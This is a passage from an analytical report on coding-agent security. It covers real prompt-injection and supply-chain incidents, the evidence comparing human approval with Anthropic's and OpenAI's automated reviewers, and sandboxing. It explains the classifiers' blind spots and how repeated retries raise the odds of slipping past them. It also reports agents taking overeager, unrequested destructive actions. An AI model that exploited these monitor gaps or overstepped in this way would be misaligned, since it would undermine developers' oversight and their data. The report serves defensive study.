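|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads folder, October 2026 | Planted AGENTS.md file | Settings that affect every later session, in tests | Caught mid-session; age of the file unknown | None reported | Yes, in the first session, if a prompt appeared |
| Agent in Cursor, April (second-hand report) | Repository configuration | Unknown | Theft took under two minutes | Stolen credentials | Yes, by refusing the download |
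| Hijacked session, reported September 2026 | Active session; method unknown | A worm in about 100 repositories | Not public | Stolen keys and source code | Perhaps, by checking the recommended package |
| Worm with hidden tool connections, February 2026 | Malicious npm packages | Added tool connections | Unknown | Stolen credentials; number of victims unknown | Perhaps, by noticing a misspelled package name |
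| Related worm, May 2026 | Genuine packages that attackers had altered | Commands that run when the tools start | Unknown | Stolen credentials; number of victims unknown | Unlikely |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Tampered extension | Login key and start-up scripts | Removed after about 11 hours | Machine details sent to the attacker | No |
| Codex companion tool | Tampered package | Stolen tokens that don't expire | About a month | Stolen login tokens | No |
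| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Tampered extension | Nothing reported | Days | None, according to Amazon | No, had the code run |
| Nx, August 2025 | Tampered packages | Stolen keys | Hours | Stolen credentials | No, because the malware turned the checks off |
| Cline, February 2026 | Unauthorised release | A second agent on the machine | Hours | Unwanted software installed | No |

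## Human approval compared with automated approval

In several of the real cases, a developer could have stopped the attack by refusing one odd-looking request. Anthropic has published figures on how often people refuse such requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures for the automated reviewers they now offer in place of a person. Because they offer these reviewers, both companies have an interest in showing that automated review works.

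### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic. Anthropic interprets this gap as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, as the earlier comparison of two developers showed. OpenAI's automated reviewer has an even higher approval rate, which boredom can't explain. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved.

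The 39% figure reflects a different kind of decision, since a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they see danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a bare command on a single line, which gives people less to judge than a plan or a preview of file changes. People therefore probably read plans more closely than commands, but a planted instruction usually takes effect after the user has approved the plan.

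*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A tool that learned from such approvals which actions to allow automatically would be relying on approvals that people gave without really deciding.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

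To measure how many dangerous requests people approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

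The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding one of these testers as a second check after auto mode would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

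People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain only part of the testers' poor result, since they approved about 83% even early in a session. The decline is less certain than the overall result because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. The early and late rates therefore come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

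Developers might do better on their own projects than the testers did, because the testers had no code of their own to protect and would not have had to repair any damage. But people who know someone is evaluating them are often more careful than usual. Real developers would have to be more than six times as good as these testers to match auto mode, and the artificial setting probably doesn't explain all of that gap.

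The 89% figure has its own uncertainties. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If the vendor reused a few dozen, the result depends on how auto mode handled those. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study, so auto mode could have scored well by blocking almost every command. An earlier test, described below, suggests that it doesn't do this.

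The study recorded only whether people approved one prompt, so it couldn't show whether a developer would have noticed a problem a minute later and stopped the session.

### Independent evidence on fatigue

Research from outside the two companies mostly supports the idea that people check less over time, though none of it repeats Anthropic's experiment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests on public GitHub projects in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

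Approval rates for pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which Yu and colleagues see as a sign of less scrutiny, but better code would also attract fewer comments, and they had no direct measure of code quality. Also, 28% of the reviewers became less approving.

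Some reviews fail because the approval prompt doesn't show what a command will do, and paying more attention wouldn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of file problems involving agents. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on auto-approval, so those cases show what happens without human review rather than how well it works. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't show how the command would affect the user's files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

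Asking people about more actions can make a session less safe if their attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires. Suppose a session includes ten dangerous actions. One tool asks the user about 20 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the user refuses four of those eight. Another tool asks about 200 actions, including all ten dangerous ones, but the tired user refuses only one of the ten. These numbers are invented, and the paper didn't test real people, but the decline in Anthropic's experiment is the kind of effect that would produce this result.

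### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that auto mode's first check is a detector on the company's servers, which scans files, web pages and other tool results before they reach Claude. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the detector lets the text through but adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to the user's request.

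Many of Claude's tool calls skip further review. Auto mode lets Claude read and search files because those actions can't change anything. It also allows edits inside the project folder, since a developer can inspect and undo them later. Actions covered by a narrow allow-rule, such as one for a code formatter, can run too, but auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to let Claude run any code.

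Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The classifier is itself a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version) and works in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks uncertain cases. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material and may let the action run.

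Anthropic supplies more than twenty rules about what to block, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code without good reason, and bypassing review on shared systems. The classifier checks these rules, then a short list of exceptions, then whether the user authorised the action. It interprets authorisation narrowly. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches from the team's shared server. Since March, Anthropic has added rules that the user's permission can't override. To send secrets outside the company, for instance, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

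The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results of the calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. For example, if Claude follows an instruction on a web page to send a file of passwords to a stranger, the classifier receives the attempt to send the file, which the user never requested, but not the page.

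Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it also received explanations and results, it became worse at catching overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A drawback of the chosen design is that if Claude tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the job's name or made it up.

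The missing results probably matter more when an attacker has hidden harmful code in a project. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents leaked secrets by running malicious tests at users' request. Auto mode's classifier is supposed to judge a command by its real effect rather than its wording, and it can do that when the agent wrote the code during the session. If the code was already in the project, however, the classifier may receive only a test command that the user requested.

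When Claude delegates work to a subagent, auto mode's classifier reviews the assignment before the subagent starts, because the subagent would otherwise treat Claude's instruction as if it came from the user. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews all of the subagent's actions, in case something the subagent read compromised it. This second check can only attach a warning to the subagent's results.

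When auto mode refuses an action, it tells Claude to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. If Claude Code is running from a script with nobody to ask, the process stops instead.

### How many dangerous actions get through

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The table shows how much the second stage changed the results.

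| Test set | What the rate measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this because a reviewer that blocked one in twelve harmless actions would constantly interrupt long tasks.

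The 17% figure represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an Anthropic employee refused at the time or that someone flagged afterwards. It excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which auto mode may handle better or worse. Because employees stopped some of the actions in the set themselves, it can't show that auto mode performs better than people.

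In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. This suggests the classifier may do better against an attacker whose aim is unrelated to the user's request than against an agent that goes too far in carrying it out. The lower miss rate for data thefts fits this, although Anthropic generated those cases artificially.

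At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal even if nothing dangerous happens. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a refusal, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". The figure shows that refusals are fairly rare, but it doesn't show that they stop real harm.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, later tested auto mode more aggressively. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about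 2% of those the old one had caught.

Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks include those Apollo had shared, which Anthropic could prepare for, so the rate for unseen attacks alone may be higher. Anthropic warns against using 7% as the miss rate in everyday work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

A low miss rate is less reassuring if a compromised agent can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has an independent 7% chance of getting past the classifier. If the agent has to stop after three refusals in a row, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 20% over the first three attempts. If it can continue until the twentieth refusal, the chance rises to about 77%. Real attempts probably aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks an action will often block a slightly different version of it. Still, the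 limit of 20 would give an attacker in a long session many more chances than the limit of three in a row.

### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in everyday use by examining Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity.

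The comparison wasn't randomised. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced or doing less risky work. Permission rules could also explain some of the difference, because broad allow-rules let many commands run unreviewed in Manual mode, while auto mode suspends those rules. In that case, part of the gap would be between automated review and no review, not between automated and human review.

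The percentages also count only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged ten of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, the reported rates would mean 0.63 seriously harmful sessions per 1,000 with manual approval and 0.72 with auto mode, which would reverse the ranking. Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flags each kind of session, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

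These figures are useful because they come from real work, and they are consistent with the tester experiment. But they mostly describe agents that made mistakes or went too far, since Anthropic didn't separate out sessions involving an attacker.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review makes fewer decisions because it checks only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 agent actions from use inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox, without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and asked the user about the other three. With manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

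Unlike auto mode's classifier, Auto-review usually receives the results of the agent's tool calls and the agent's messages to the user. OpenAI says it can also look up information itself, but rarely does. Auto-review can therefore check where the name of a file or job came from, but it can also be exposed to planted text. Trębacz and colleagues say that human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

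In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions. It missed only 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added attacks that deleted or altered data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review mostly allowed the added cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed. If so, some of these cases aren't really misses, and the miss rate depends heavily on who decides what counts as dangerous.

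Codex interrupts the turn after Auto-review refuses three actions in a row, or ten in its last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but Auto-review also checks the retry and can refuse it again.

OpenAI does not promise that these measures will stop an attack. Harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

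### What zero successful attacks can establish

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

Anthropic reports the results as percentages. The counts below are calculated from those percentages, assuming that Anthropic's average for Claude without auto mode covers the same three models.

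| Models | Successful attacks without automated review | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 2 of 2,160 (0.09%) | 0 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 137 of 720 (19.03%) | 42 of 720 (5.83%) |

Without auto mode, the Claude models resisted all but about two attacks, so the test provides much more evidence about the models' resistance than about the reviewer's effectiveness. The benefit of auto-review was much more visible with GPT-5.6 Sol, where it prevented about 70% of the attacks that otherwise succeeded, though the Codex agent remained easier to hijack overall.

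The zero is also imprecise because it comes from only 72 scenarios. Running each one ten times shows whether the same attack sometimes works, but it doesn't test new kinds of attack. If 4% of similar scenarios could defeat auto mode, a sample of 72 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The result is therefore compatible with a weakness in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. Treating all 720 attempts on a model as independent would lower that limit to about 0.4%, which is too optimistic.

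Even the 4% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had refined them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer models. Adapting them can make a big difference, as the earlier web-browsing test of GPT-5.5 showed.

Anthropic paid for the test and published the results in support of its own product. Trajectory Labs was fair to OpenAI in some ways, giving both products the same browser connection and running GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. But the test didn't cover the protections built into each company's own browser extension. The attacks succeeded much more often against OpenAI's model in browser tasks, and that gap might be smaller with those protections on.

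The comparison was also out of date within weeks. It used the versions available on 17 July, and Anthropic noted in its 7 August post that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a 5 August Codex release with safer Auto-review defaults for models with strong hacking skills. This may be a separate update, since it came out in the same week as Anthropic's post, not the week before.

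TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts in OpenAI's own tests. This is lower than Trajectory Labs' 5.83% and 19.03%, but it doesn't contradict them because the attacks and settings were different.

### Dangers that a reviewer can't see in the command

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attack outside Trajectory Labs' test set ran his code in most trials against Claude Code in auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions. The finding is therefore compatible with the zero in the earlier test, but an attacker who can run code on a developer's machine can do the same harm whichever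 category the attack belongs to.

Rehberger also found that in a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode's reviewer blocked the attempt.

The same blind spot can cause accidents without an attacker. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed the command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote the project's source code, and in the other, a command for updating a database also deleted three tables. A person reading the prompt would probably have approved both commands, since the wording didn't show the damage they would do.

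The paper's solution is to run the command in a sandbox first and show an automated reviewer what changed. With this evidence, the reviewer blocked both commands, and the agent then completed the tasks safely. The trial run added about half a second to each command that the reviewer allowed. These are two chosen examples, so they don't show how often auto mode makes this mistake. The method could also help human reviewers.

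### Safer than typical review, or careful review?

Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. But only two of the studies, the experiment with paid testers and the analysis of flagged sessions, compared auto mode with people. Apollo and Trajectory Labs tested software without a human comparison group.

The evidence favours auto mode over typical human review. The gap in the experiment is very large, and tiredness, inattention and uninformative prompts are all reasons to expect a similar gap in practice. Auto mode's advantage should also grow over a session, because people became less likely to refuse commands and auto mode did not. This conclusion covers recognisably dangerous commands. It depends heavily on one experiment by the company that sells the product, so an independent team should repeat the experiment with developers working on their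 own code.

The same claim about Auto-review has less support, because OpenAI hasn't published a test in which people and Auto-review judged the same dangerous requests. Auto-review's miss rates are low enough that it would probably do better than Anthropic's testers, but the two judged different cases.

None of these studies measured careful reviewers. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care, and that it wasn't a drop-in replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August, Anthropic was more confident about typical users but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. To do better than auto mode, a reviewer would have to catch more than 83% to 94% of dangerous actions, depending on which of Anthropic's tests is used. An expert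 who knows the system and sees a handful of requests a day might manage that, but someone who answers a hundred prompts while trying to finish a feature probably won't.

Developers can combine human and automated approval. In auto mode, Claude Code applies permission rules before the classifier, so a team can require a person's approval for commands that affect its live systems and leave routine ones to the software. In his guide, Soldani similarly suggests Manual mode for sensitive code and unfamiliar tasks, and auto mode for limited work with a sandbox and checks on the result.

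@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a classifier to rate the risk of each proposed change to its own code. Low-risk changes, such as documentation edits, need no human approval if they pass the automated checks. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest need approval from two. Another classifier can request human review even when the rating doesn't require it.

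In November 2026, Anthropic began offering customers Claude Ship, in which an agent can approve pull requests under a policy that the team writes. Anthropic advises most customers to begin in a mode where the agent only observes, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). On Anthropic's own team, the number of accepted pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. That drop is encouraging about ordinary bugs, but the count would miss a well-hidden backdoor, because a team only undoes a change after finding a problem with it.

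The policy is a file in the repository, so it is another target for configuration tampering. It takes effect only from the project's main branch, so a stranger can't change the rules just by putting a new policy in a pull request. But someone who got a change to the file accepted could reduce human review of everything that followed, which is a good reason to have a person approve changes to it.

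A company can also test how careful its own reviewers are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as Anthropic's vendor did. It also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the work being approved. A developer who wants the task finished by the end of the day has a reason to click "approve", however clearly the prompt describes the risk.

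## Limiting what a compromised session can reach

Human and automated reviewers both let some dangerous actions through. Limits on reach still apply when that happens.

### How each limit reduces the damage

A sandbox's limits on files and network addresses apply to a command and to any program the command starts. Anthropic contrasts this with permission checks, which evaluate a command before it runs. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the running program, so the limits hold even if the command does more than its name suggests. A sandbox can therefore stop the malicious test suites described earlier from sending anything out, and can do the same for attacks like Rehberger's, in which the model never followed planted instructions.

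A proxy can enforce a list of approved network destinations by receiving all traffic and forwarding only connections to listed sites. File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines. If only its network access were limited, it could alter the system to regain that access.

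Broad entries weaken the list of approved sites. Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the site but doesn't normally inspect the encrypted traffic. If a team approves github.com so that the agent can download code, an attacker may be able to upload stolen files to their own GitHub project.

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can reach with a stolen key, and a short lifetime limits how long the key works. If a key lasts one hour and an attacker steals it at a random moment, it works for another 30 minutes on average. That is enough time to copy a database, so short-lived keys still need narrow permissions. Claude Code can also hide a key from sandboxed commands by giving them a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real key only on requests to approved sites. The placeholder doesn't work anywhere else, but a compromised session can still use the key on those sites while it runs.

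A disposable environment is a container or virtual machine that its owner deletes after the task. Deleting it removes any start-up scripts, altered settings or poisoned memory if the next session starts from a clean copy, but it can't bring back data that has already left the environment.

A code-hosting service can protect shared code by blocking changes to a protected branch, usually the main one, until someone approves a pull request. This works only if the agent's credentials don't let it approve its own request or switch off the rule. A build pipeline may also run the proposed code before anyone reviews it, so the pipeline needs its own limits.

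### The same night on a laptop and in a container

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a project's tests overnight in bypass mode. The agent follows an instruction planted in the project's files, which tells it to collect passwords and keys, send them out and keep access for later.

In one version, the agent runs without a sandbox on the developer's laptop, which holds credentials that control the company's cloud servers and databases. In the other, it runs in a container with a fresh copy of one repository and the libraries it needs. The container can connect only to the AI model's service, through a program outside the container that adds the login key. In the morning, that program collects the changed files, opens a pull request and deletes the container.

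| | Laptop with cloud credentials | Disposable container |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can read | Every file the developer can open, and whatever the cloud credentials unlock | One repository, including any passwords left in it |
| What can be sent out | All of it, to any address | Nothing to the attacker's server; the model's provider still receives the text the agent reads |
| What can change | Files on the laptop, cloud servers and data, and every repository the developer can write to | The container's copy of the project, and a proposed change that awaits review |
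| What can remain | Start-up scripts, altered agent settings, new cloud accounts and stolen keys | Harmful code in the proposed change |

The container doesn't make the compromise less likely or end it sooner, but it gives the attacker far less to work with.

An attacker can steal data even if the agent can reach only one approved destination. For example, the attacker could have the agent upload the project to the service that runs the model, using the attacker's account. The program outside the session that limits the agent's network access prevents this only if it replaces every login the agent sends with the company's own.

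Claude Code's built-in sandbox falls between the two versions and is off by default. When a developer turns it on, commands can change only the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added, but they can still read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials. In bypass mode, Claude Code also allows connections to unlisted sites unless someone has locked the list, and it lets the agent rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox without asking. With those defaults, the overnight attacker could still steal the cloud credentials and leave a start-up script.

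The developer can close these gaps by locking the list, turning off the rerun option and naming the credential files to hide. Preventing Claude Code from starting when the sandbox isn't working also helps, because by default it runs without one.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run outside it. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or similar enclosure to put everything behind one boundary.

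### Keeping attackers away from the settings

These limits are settings, so an attacker who can change the settings can remove the limits. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from changing its settings files, hooks and list of tool connections, even in folders where those commands can otherwise write. It also protects files that other programs run automatically, such as the shell's start-up files. According to Anthropic, a user can't exempt one of these files from this protection without turning off file isolation completely.

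A project's CLAUDE.md isn't on the documented list of protected files. A team can require a named person to approve changes to it and other instruction files, using a tool that reveals invisible characters. Build pipelines can also load these files from the main branch instead of the pull request under review.

A downloaded project can weaken the sandbox too. Its settings file can name commands to run outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode those commands run without a prompt. Claude Code ignores these entries if an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory.

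OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. Administrators can limit Codex to approved MCP servers, and OpenAI says a server's name and identity must both match. This blocks a lookalike server, but it doesn't detect whether an approved server's behavior has changed since someone reviewed it.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own setup. Codex has to use a sandbox, though OpenAI lets common harmless commands run outside it without approval. Codex fetches web pages only from OpenAI's stored copies, needs approval to connect to unfamiliar sites, and keeps its login credentials in the operating system's protected store.

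Administrators' policies can have gaps. In Claude Code, an administrator's on/off settings override the developer's, but the program normally combines lists from both. The University of Vermont tells its users that they can widen what sandboxed commands read but can't undo an administrator's "deny" rule. Anthropic lets administrators lock the lists of readable folders and network sites, but not the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Malicious software with the developer's access could probably add commands to that list as easily as the developer could.

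Plugins need a check on the exact version as well as the name, which the agents in the Plugin4Shell demonstration failed to make.

### Few written security rules have a matching control

Many developers write an agent's limits into an instruction file, which the model has to interpret. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many of these rules Claude Code could enforce with its built-in controls. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files from GitHub and extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "never" or "must". An AI classifier judged whether each passage was a security rule and whether a documented control could enforce it without extra code.

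The classifier marked 870 passages as security rules and found a matching control for 144 of them, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages and then settled their disagreements. They estimated the share with a matching control at 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%).

The human figure is lower because only about 35% of the classifier's matches were correct, which leaves roughly 50. The classifier also missed about a third of the security rules, so the true total was probably closer to 1,160 than 870. Fifty out of 1,160 is a little over 4%, in line with the practitioners' estimate.

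The result depends on what counts as a match. Under the strict standard, a control had to cover the whole rule, including its conditions. Claude Code can block a particular command, but it can't enforce "run npm publish only when cutting a release" because it can't detect whether a release is under way. It also can't enforce "never commit secrets" because its controls don't inspect what a change contains. One practitioner used a looser standard, which only required a control to target the right command, file or site, and got 14.3%.

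Most of the files came from new and little-known projects, and the keyword search found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a file. Yan also didn't count hooks or build pipeline checks, which some teams may use to enforce their rules.

Limiting what an agent can reach can achieve the purpose of some of the 95.6% of rules that didn't match a built-in control. For example, no built-in control can enforce "never put customer data in logs", but an agent in a container without customer data can't break that rule.

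### What official guidance recommends

Security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give similar advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend:

- giving each agent the least access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the job is complete;
- isolating agents and preventing them from changing their own privileges or writing to logs;
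- keeping an approved list of tools and versions;
- requiring human approval for actions that are costly to get wrong, such as deleting critical records.

The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Much of the everyday work described earlier is probably too risky or sensitive to qualify, because a developer's laptop often holds credentials for important systems.

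The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. It recommended sandboxing and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

NIST, the US standards agency, asked for views on securing agents. The most common recommendations were minimal access, isolation and controls on running agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the replies, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The replies came from companies and other organisations, some of which sell security products, and are not NIST guidance.

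This agreement is useful, but the joint guidance doesn't estimate how much harm its recommendations prevent. *GitInject* provides some direct evidence from testing defences, but only for build pipelines.

### How much restrictions cost the agent

Researchers have measured the cost of restrictions more thoroughly than the protection. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, a standard test of coding agents. Each agent tried every task three times under three policies:

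- an open policy, with administrator rights and unrestricted file and network access;
- a policy that removed only the administrator rights;
- a strict policy that also made system folders read-only and limited network access to an approved list of 205 domains.

The operating system enforced the limits, and the agents learned of them only when an action failed.

Every agent had a lower success rate and a higher average cost per task under the strict policy than under the open one. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, and its cost rose by 21.4%.

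Part of the loss was unavoidable because the strict policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, and the file and network limits lowered it by less than two more points. The split might have been different if the researchers had added the restrictions in another order. But a developer whose agent already runs without administrator rights might lose little by adding similar limits.

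Most of the losses came from tasks where the usual solution no longer worked. Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on those 32 tasks, but only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 where it still worked. A team could therefore find many of the problems by trying its routine jobs under a planned policy before giving agents the work.

Agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. They usually kept looking for another way, then ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. In two tasks examined more closely, almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building software from source when a download failed. This persistence could also add some risk, because an agent looking for substitutes may read more untrusted material.

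The study had no attacker, so it measured only how much the limits hindered the agent's work. The strict policy also left files readable, while the container in the overnight example has tighter limits, so an agent there would probably fail more often on tasks that need a download. But Davidovich and colleagues deliberately didn't adapt the approved list to the tasks, and a real team would add the sites its projects need. Their employer, Accomplish AI, paid for the study.

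### The pressure to widen access

When a limit blocks useful work, the quickest fix is often to make an exception. Anthropic's documentation lists many tools that don't work properly in Claude Code's sandbox, including Docker, most programs that connect to databases and, on Macs, some common ways of using GitHub. The sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, and on Linux it needs extra packages.

Anthropic's usual fix for a tool that doesn't work in the sandbox is to run it outside, where it has the developer's full access. If a developer makes this exception for Docker Compose to start a test database, an attacker who controls the agent could have it write the file that describes which programs to start, and then run them without the sandbox's limits. Allow-rules can have a similar effect, because a rule that approves a command also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox.

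Temporary exceptions avoid some of this build-up. In auto mode, Claude can name the sites a command needs, and if the classifier approves, Claude Code allows access to them for that command only. By contrast, if a developer clicks "don't ask again" for a site, it stays accessible in later sessions.

### What isolation leaves open

Even perfect isolation wouldn't protect a team that approves harmful code. *Your AI, My Shell* showed that an agent can write an attacker's command into a project's source code. In the overnight example, that command would be in the morning's pull request. If someone approved it, it could run on colleagues' laptops and the company's servers, with access the container didn't have.

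Isolation therefore makes the final review more important. This has some advantages, because a reviewer can spend an hour on a proposed change before any harm has occurred. But a long run can produce thousands of lines of code, and an attacker needs only a few malicious ones. Smaller pull requests would help, as would separate approval for changes to build scripts and third-party libraries, where a short edit can bring in a lot of outside code.

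A compromised agent can also ask a person to run a harmful command outside the container. Its final message might tell the developer to run one more command on their laptop to finish the setup. The container can't block that command, and the developer may trust it because it seems to come from their own agent.

The boundary can also fail. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there may let a program escape. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for virtual machines instead in its reply to NIST. Each virtual machine runs its own operating system, which puts another barrier between the agent and the host.

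## Monitoring whole sessions and responding to a compromise

Isolation limits the damage from a compromised session, but someone still has to notice the compromise and clean up after it. Reviewers who judge one action at a time can miss the compromise, because some harm is visible only when several actions are read together.

### When every step looks fine

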